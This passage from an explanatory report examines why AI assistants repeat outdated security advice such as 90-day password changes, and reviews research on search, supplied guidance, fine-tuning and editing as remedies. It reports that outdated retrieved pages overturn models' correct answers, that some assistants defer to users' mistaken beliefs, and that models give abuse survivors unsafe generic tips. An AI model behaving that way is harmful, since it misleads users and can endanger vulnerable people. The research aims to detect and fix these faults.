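For the third request, the tester repeats the policy request but asks for a policy "for 2026". If the 90-day rule disappears, a reminder of the date was enough for the model to give the current advice. If the rule appears in policies but never in everyday tips, the model may be imitating typical company policies, which include a line about password expiry.

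The tester should make the same change to control items. If adding "2026" makes an assistant drop both the 90-day rule and the advice to install software updates promptly, it may just be avoiding familiar advice in general rather than drawing on information about a revision.

### Training on the answers people prefer

The training that turns a base model into an assistant might also bring back old advice if the people who compare answers prefer familiar tips or choose longer lists because they look more thorough.

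This is plausible, but no published study appears to show that it happens. *Facts Fade Fast* says that GPT-4o probably picked up its habit of citing unnamed "studies" from preference training, but that concerns the style of the answers, not which advice they contain.

Raters could plausibly make this mistake. The three security experts who assessed the newer password advice in 2019 all called it harmful, and ordinary raters would probably know less about NIST's revision than the experts did.

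A small experiment could test the idea by showing raters two answers that are identical except that one also says to change passwords every 90 days. If raters usually choose the answer with the tip, they may like the tip because it is familiar, or they may just prefer a longer answer. A second comparison, using an extra line that is equally long but less familiar, would help separate these explanations.

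Open models allow a more direct check, because developers often release the base model as well as the assistant made from it. The tester can measure how probable each model makes an old and a new version of the same tip. If the old version is more probable relative to the new one in the assistant than in the base model, something in the later training favoured it, although the comparison can't show whether human preferences were responsible. Measuring probabilities is better here than collecting written answers. When Hossain and colleagues let their base models write freely, much of the output didn't name anyone.

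### Matching patterns to causes

The tester should start with the easiest check, which is whether the assistant is following an organisation that still recommends or requires the practice. An assistant that tells a shop to change passwords every 90 days and cites PCI DSS may be correct. The next step is to compare revision dates with the cutoff, which needs only the existing results. The direct question and the policy request come after that because they need a few dozen new answers. Searching training text is slow and possible only for open models, so it makes sense to leave it until last.

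More than one row of this table can apply to the same assistant. The last column lists what the tester should rule out before settling on a cause.

| Pattern of answers | Likely cause | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Names an organisation that still requires or recommends the practice | Experts disagree, or another rule is in force | The organisation's advice is for someone else |
| Old advice mainly on revisions made after the cutoff or shortly before it | The training text had little or nothing about the revision | The recent items are also the most obscure |
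| Old advice on revisions of any age, especially where old pages outnumber new ones | The amount of old text | Many of the "old" pages quote the rule in order to reject it |
| Correct on the direct question, old advice in policies and tips | The model has learned the revision but doesn't apply it | The direct question gave away the answer |
| Old advice in policies but not in tips | Imitation of the usual policy document | The tips were too short to mention the subject |
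| Old advice more likely from the assistant than from its base model | Later training, perhaps on preferred answers | The two models received different prompts |
| Old advice only when the user already believes it | Deference to the user | The assistant also accepts made-up rules |
| Current advice with search off, old advice with search on | An old page in the search results | The answers vary that much by chance |

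## Getting current advice from an assistant

The easiest remedy for outdated advice is a more specific question, with the issuing body named and a date requested, such as "What does NIST currently say about regular password changes, and when did that change?" Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date to a question brought out newer facts far more often than telling a model to be up to date. But if the model never learned of a revision, a better question isn't enough, and the user needs a search, a supplied document or a change to the model itself.

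### Turning on search

Search helps less than people might expect, at least in medicine. Guan and colleagues connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model search medical databases and the web, and asked them the 721 questions in TempoMed-Bench again. The table shows how often each model answered correctly for the current guideline, and for an earlier one when the question named an earlier year.

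| Model | Search tool | Current guidance | Earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

On current guidance, GPT-5 gained 5.6 points with ToolUniverse and lost 3.15 with Biomni. The gain of about 40 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of about 23 could be. The results are therefore better evidence that search can fail to help than that it does harm. The largest gain, 14 points, came on earlier guidance, where a search could add the most to GPT-5's existing knowledge.

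Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model was asked about follow-up care for a rare digestive tumour under a 2022 Spanish guideline. The model found the guideline, but its searches also returned older guidance, a separate guideline from 2023 and a general review article. It answered incorrectly, which the researchers attribute to the conflicting pages.

Their search log suggests another possible cause. When the model opened the guideline's entry in PubMed, it got only the abstract, which doesn't cover follow-up care. Similarly, an assistant could find the right NIST publication on passwords without reading the paragraph that contains the rule, then fill the gap from a blog post.

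A much simpler search also produced mixed results. For each of the 512 changed questions in MedChangeQA, *Facts Fade Fast* added the abstract of the first PubMed result to the prompt. F1 scores against the latest verdicts rose in all five models tested, by between 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3 and 16.2 for Qwen 2.5. But the highest final score, Qwen's, was only 42.2, compared with about 33 for random guessing.

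These models are much less capable than today's best, and the search tools differ from those built into ordinary assistants. A current assistant may search better, but it will still find old pages.

### When search finds the old page

An old page can make an assistant's answers worse than they would be without search. *Stale-Document Poisoning* measured this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then showed it one outdated statement labelled with its year.

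On medical questions, the outdated statement overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A developer who adds an instruction like that to prevent invented answers could therefore make outdated answers more common.

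Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. It gave up only 2 of 18 on software and 2 of 15 on platform policies, though those samples are small. The study didn't cover personal security advice, so it is unclear which of these results better predicts how models handle password questions.

#### Ranking pages by date and authority

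One remedy is to rank newer pages higher before the model reads them. The same study tested a formula that gave equal weight to a page's relevance and its date, with a small bonus for wording that marked the page as replacing earlier advice. Each search covered one current document and two outdated ones.

With accurate dates, the formula reduced how often the models' correct answers were overturned, by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half were still overturned. The formula had little effect without dates, and it never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

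Even with accurate dates, this kind of ranking favours new pages that repeat old warnings, such as the recent news articles about public Wi-Fi.

Ranking sources by authority as well as recency could help. *META-RAG* (2025), a method for choosing medical evidence, scores each article from 1 to 7 by type of publication, then adds at most one point for recency. A strong older study can therefore outrank a weak new one. NYU's page on AI advice similarly recommends that developers prefer a product's own documentation, government guidance and academic research to marketing and forums.

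That order would remove many bad sources, but it isn't enough. It could still favor the FBI's 2023 warning about charging stations because it is government guidance, or a university's password policy because it comes from an academic institution. For security advice, the order needs to name the responsible body for each topic.

#### Saying when the old advice ended

Of the remedies in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, stating when the old advice stopped applying worked best. For 50 reversals in expert advice, the paper showed each model the same old document twice, once with a date when the advice was still valid and once with a later date. A model that used the dates properly would change its answer between the two.

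Given only the dates, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in 6 of 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 7. When the prompt also included information about when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50. Llama did so in 47 when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller versions of both models improved much less.

A page marked "2015" helps an assistant much less than one marked "withdrawn in June 2017". Most old web pages have no withdrawal notice, so a developer usually has to supply one.

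### Supplying the new guidance

Giving the model the current rule avoids the search problem. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, each of six models answered at least 86 of 87 questions correctly when given the current medical document. But each document was a single sentence that stated the answer. Real guidelines have conditions and exceptions, and a model can get the main point right while leaving those out.

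Zeng and colleagues tested this harder task with ChronoEvo, their collection of 1,709 revisions, which come from 275 series of guidelines. They set up three conditions:

- **Full evidence:** the model received the topic, the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, with the year of each. The prompt asked it to update the recommendation.
- **Old recommendation only:** the model received the topic and the old recommendation, and the prompt asked for current guidance.
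- **Closed book:** the model received only the topic.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition, which is the easiest of the three because the prompt indicates that there is something to update. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the new recommendation. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
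|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall looks less alarming given the middle column, which shows that at least 13.7% of its answers were clinically correct but incomplete. Larger models generally did better on all three measures. But the gap between recognising a change and fully applying it barely narrowed between the small and large Qwen models, from 32.3 points to 30.8, and that difference could be due to chance.

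#### Which changes leave old advice behind

Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept outdated content about as often when a revision extended a recommendation to more people (10.6% of answers) or restricted it to fewer (9.2%) as when it changed the recommendation's strength or certainty. The model kept outdated content less often when a recommendation was new, probably because there was less old advice to keep. Changes to a recommendation's strength, procedures, or the people it covers were still linked to more outdated content after the researchers controlled for the length of the text, the similarity of the old and new wording, and the years between guidelines.

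The model also left out parts of the new advice. When one recommendation replaced another, it recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully applied only 41.1%. The rate of full application was highest, at 72.0%, when a guideline had removed a recommendation without replacing it.

An assistant can probably report the change in advice on regular password changes more easily, because it mostly removes a rule. NIST's length rule is harder because it has a condition. An assistant that says "NIST requires 15 characters" reflects the revision but omits the lower minimum for logins with a second factor.

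#### Telling the model to put the update first

Qwen3-4B also received a stronger instruction to put the new evidence ahead of the old recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that combined incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully applied the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could easily be chance.

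The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so a developer who supplies current documents might as well use it. But it reduced the number of answers with outdated content by only about 27 out of 1,709. The model's main problem was evidently that it omitted details of the new advice, which an instruction about priority doesn't address. The researchers tested the instruction only on this small model.

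#### The clinicians' check

GPT-5 scored the answers, so two surgeons independently assessed 300 of them without seeing its scores, then settled their disagreements. They found that 92.3% recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% applied the revision fully. GPT-5 had scored slightly more of the same answers, 57.3%, as fully applying it. The sample deliberately included extra cases of certain kinds of revision, so these percentages don't describe the whole collection.

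The surgeons judged 61 of the 144 answers that didn't fully apply the revision to be clinically incorrect, and the other 83 to be incomplete but consistent with the new guidance. A security tester could likewise separate answers that are merely incomplete, such as one that omits the date of NIST's revision, from answers that could leave an account open, such as one that omits the need to change a stolen password.

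### Changing the model

A developer can also try to put the new advice into the model itself. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples after it is finished, or use knowledge editing, which is meant to change particular facts without large-scale retraining.

Huang and colleagues updated Qwen3-4B's knowledge of cancer guidance and compared both with retrieval, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. They built their training examples around current recommendations that the model had rejected. They then tested each version on SEER-Bench, which has 1,992 cases about how far a cancer has spread, and on HealthBench Professional, which covers a wider range of clinical conversations.

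| Method | SEER-Bench accuracy | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, best format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, three other formats | 61.5% to 62.7% | 0.237 to 0.253 |
| Retrieval, two methods | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Fine-tuning worked best, especially when each exercise described several patients and gave a single list of possible answers for all of them. The model then had to learn which recommendation suited which patient. A security version might have the model match advice to a home user, a shop that takes cards and an employee whose password has leaked.

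Editing also made the model much worse at general clinical conversations, which a developer who tested only the revised advice would have missed. RECIPE raised the cancer score almost as much as fine-tuning did, but the model lost 60% of its general conversation score. With AlphaEdit, the model lost 65% of that score, and its cancer score hardly improved.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning could come from practice with cancer cases, since SEER-Bench measures whether a model applies current rules correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 67.3% without retraining. For many developers, switching to a stronger model would be easier than retraining a small one.

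Other research has tried to make model editing more useful. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that editing a model with explanations it wrote itself worked better than existing methods and carried over better to related questions. *MedREK* (2025) points out that a revised guideline often changes several related facts at once, while most medical editing methods handle one at a time. Password advice has the same problem, because changing a model's answers about NIST might not change the password expiry clause it writes in a company policy.

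### When a correction goes too far

An assistant that rejects outdated advice more readily may also reject advice that is still good. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, the small Llama model was asked to label medical recommendations as current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled all 87 outdated ones superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a security test, the control items on unchanged advice should reveal the same error.

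Labelling advice as superseded didn't reliably improve the model's answers, either. When a separate prompt told the model to follow the document, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong after seeing outdated recommendations that it had labelled superseded. It could answer all 53 correctly without them.

Current advice can also be wrong for some people, such as the manager of a shop that must follow PCI DSS, so a correction has to include the exceptions.

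General advice is riskier for people facing abuse from a partner. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The prompt for GPT-4o and Claude said the user was a victim of abuse and wanted solutions that put safety first. Experts found some fault with 86% of the 268 answers they assessed. They judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest share of the four, and 74% of Aimee's.

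Many of the faults were ordinary security tips given in the wrong situations. The models recommended changing passwords in 16 cases of online harassment where it probably wouldn't help, including one in which a former partner had posted a sexual video. They gave the same advice in 11 cases involving shared accounts. In 80 cases they failed to warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate.

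NIST's exception for compromised passwords doesn't solve this. A woman whose partner knows her password has good reason to change it, but if he also has spyware on her phone, he may see the new one and learn that she suspects him. She may need a safe device and a plan first. These models are old now, and the study didn't use their reasoning modes, but more current password advice wouldn't have fixed the problem. The assistant needs to consider who else can use the phone or account before recommending a change.

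### What users and developers can do

A user can take three steps without any technical knowledge. The table lists each step and how well researchers have tested it.

| Step for a user | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Name the issuing body, and ask what changed and when | Partly tested. Dates in questions helped with facts about office-holders, but there appears to be no test of this wording on security advice |
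| Open the source and find the passage that supports the answer | Untested as a remedy, but assistants have cited pages that contradicted their answers |
| Mention any workplace rule or personal danger | Untested as a remedy. Models often gave abuse survivors general advice even when the question described the danger |

The source matters most when the answer includes a number or a rule that someone must follow. For a password policy, the user should check the rule's verb as well as its topic, since "SHOULD NOT" and "SHALL NOT" have different consequences. If the assistant can't name a document, or the document doesn't contain the claimed rule, the user should treat the answer as unconfirmed.

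A developer can start by giving the assistant a dated guidance file along with relevant questions. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a useful model for this, a research system for querying British clinical guidelines. The system's developers took the guidelines directly from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues them, and recorded the date, July 16, 2025.

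For security advice, the revision record already contains most of what the file needs. An entry on password changes might read:

> NIST has advised organisations against requiring regular password changes since June 2017, and its guidelines have prohibited it since August 1, 2025. Don't recommend scheduled changes to the general public. Recommend a change after a compromise, but first consider whether someone dangerous has access to the person's devices. Businesses covered by PCI DSS may have to require changes every 90 days. Last checked: [date].

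The entry gives the date the old advice ended and lists the exceptions, so the assistant doesn't have to infer them from two publication dates. The amount of evidence for the remaining steps varies considerably.

| Step for a developer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Supply the current guidance | Tested in medicine. Models usually recognise the change but often leave out details |
| State when the old advice stopped applying | Tested on 50 reversals. Very effective in two large models, much less so in small ones |
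| Tell the model to put the update first | Tested on one small model. Slightly less outdated content, no clear gain in full application |
| Rank sources by date | Tested in medicine and law. A modest gain with accurate dates, and harmful with wrong ones |
| Rank sources by the responsible body for each topic | Recommended, but apparently untested on security advice |
| Fine-tune the model | Tested on cancer guidance in small models. A moderate gain that depends on the format of the examples |
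| Retest after each model change | A check rather than a remedy. Some newer versions in *HelpBench* did no better than older ones |

Supplying a short, well-maintained file is the best place to start. The file is easy to update when NIST publishes a new edition, and the developer can use it with another model. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the advice is too long to supply with each question.

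### Checking that the repair worked

A repair is done when the assistant gives outdated advice less often on items the developer didn't use in the repair, and does no worse on the control items. Retesting just the items used in the repair would only show that the assistant can repeat the corrections.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ten revised pieces of advice and holds back another ten. Before fine-tuning, 25% of the model's answers are outdated in each group. Afterwards, 3% are outdated in the trained group and 24% in the held-back group. These invented numbers would mean that the model had learned the ten corrections but not a general preference for current advice.

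The developer should interpret the same test slightly differently for a guidance file, because the file can supply only the revisions it contains. If the held-back items don't improve, the developer should report that the file fixes only the listed advice, and decide whether to add more. The developer should also ask about the listed items in new ways, for example by requesting a company policy if the repair used direct questions.

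Related items have to stay in the same group when a developer divides them for training and testing. Zeng and colleagues divided ChronoEvo into 1,367 revisions for training, 171 for adjusting a method and 171 for the final test, and kept each guideline series within one group. This is difficult for security advice, since most of the revisions with a clear date come from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*. A developer may have to divide the items by topic instead, with password rules in one group and other login methods in the other. That is a weaker test, because training on one part of the document may help with another.

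Ten held-back items are also too few to detect a small improvement. Suppose the developer asks each one ten times, 18% of the answers are outdated, and answers to the same item correlate at 0.6, as in the earlier example. The standard error is then nearly 10 percentage points. Comparing the same items before and after the repair reduces the uncertainty, but a fall from 18% to 12% could still be due to chance.

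Held-back items are also no longer useful for testing once the developer uses them to improve the repair. If the assistant fails on one and the developer adds it to the guidance file, the next retest needs a new item.
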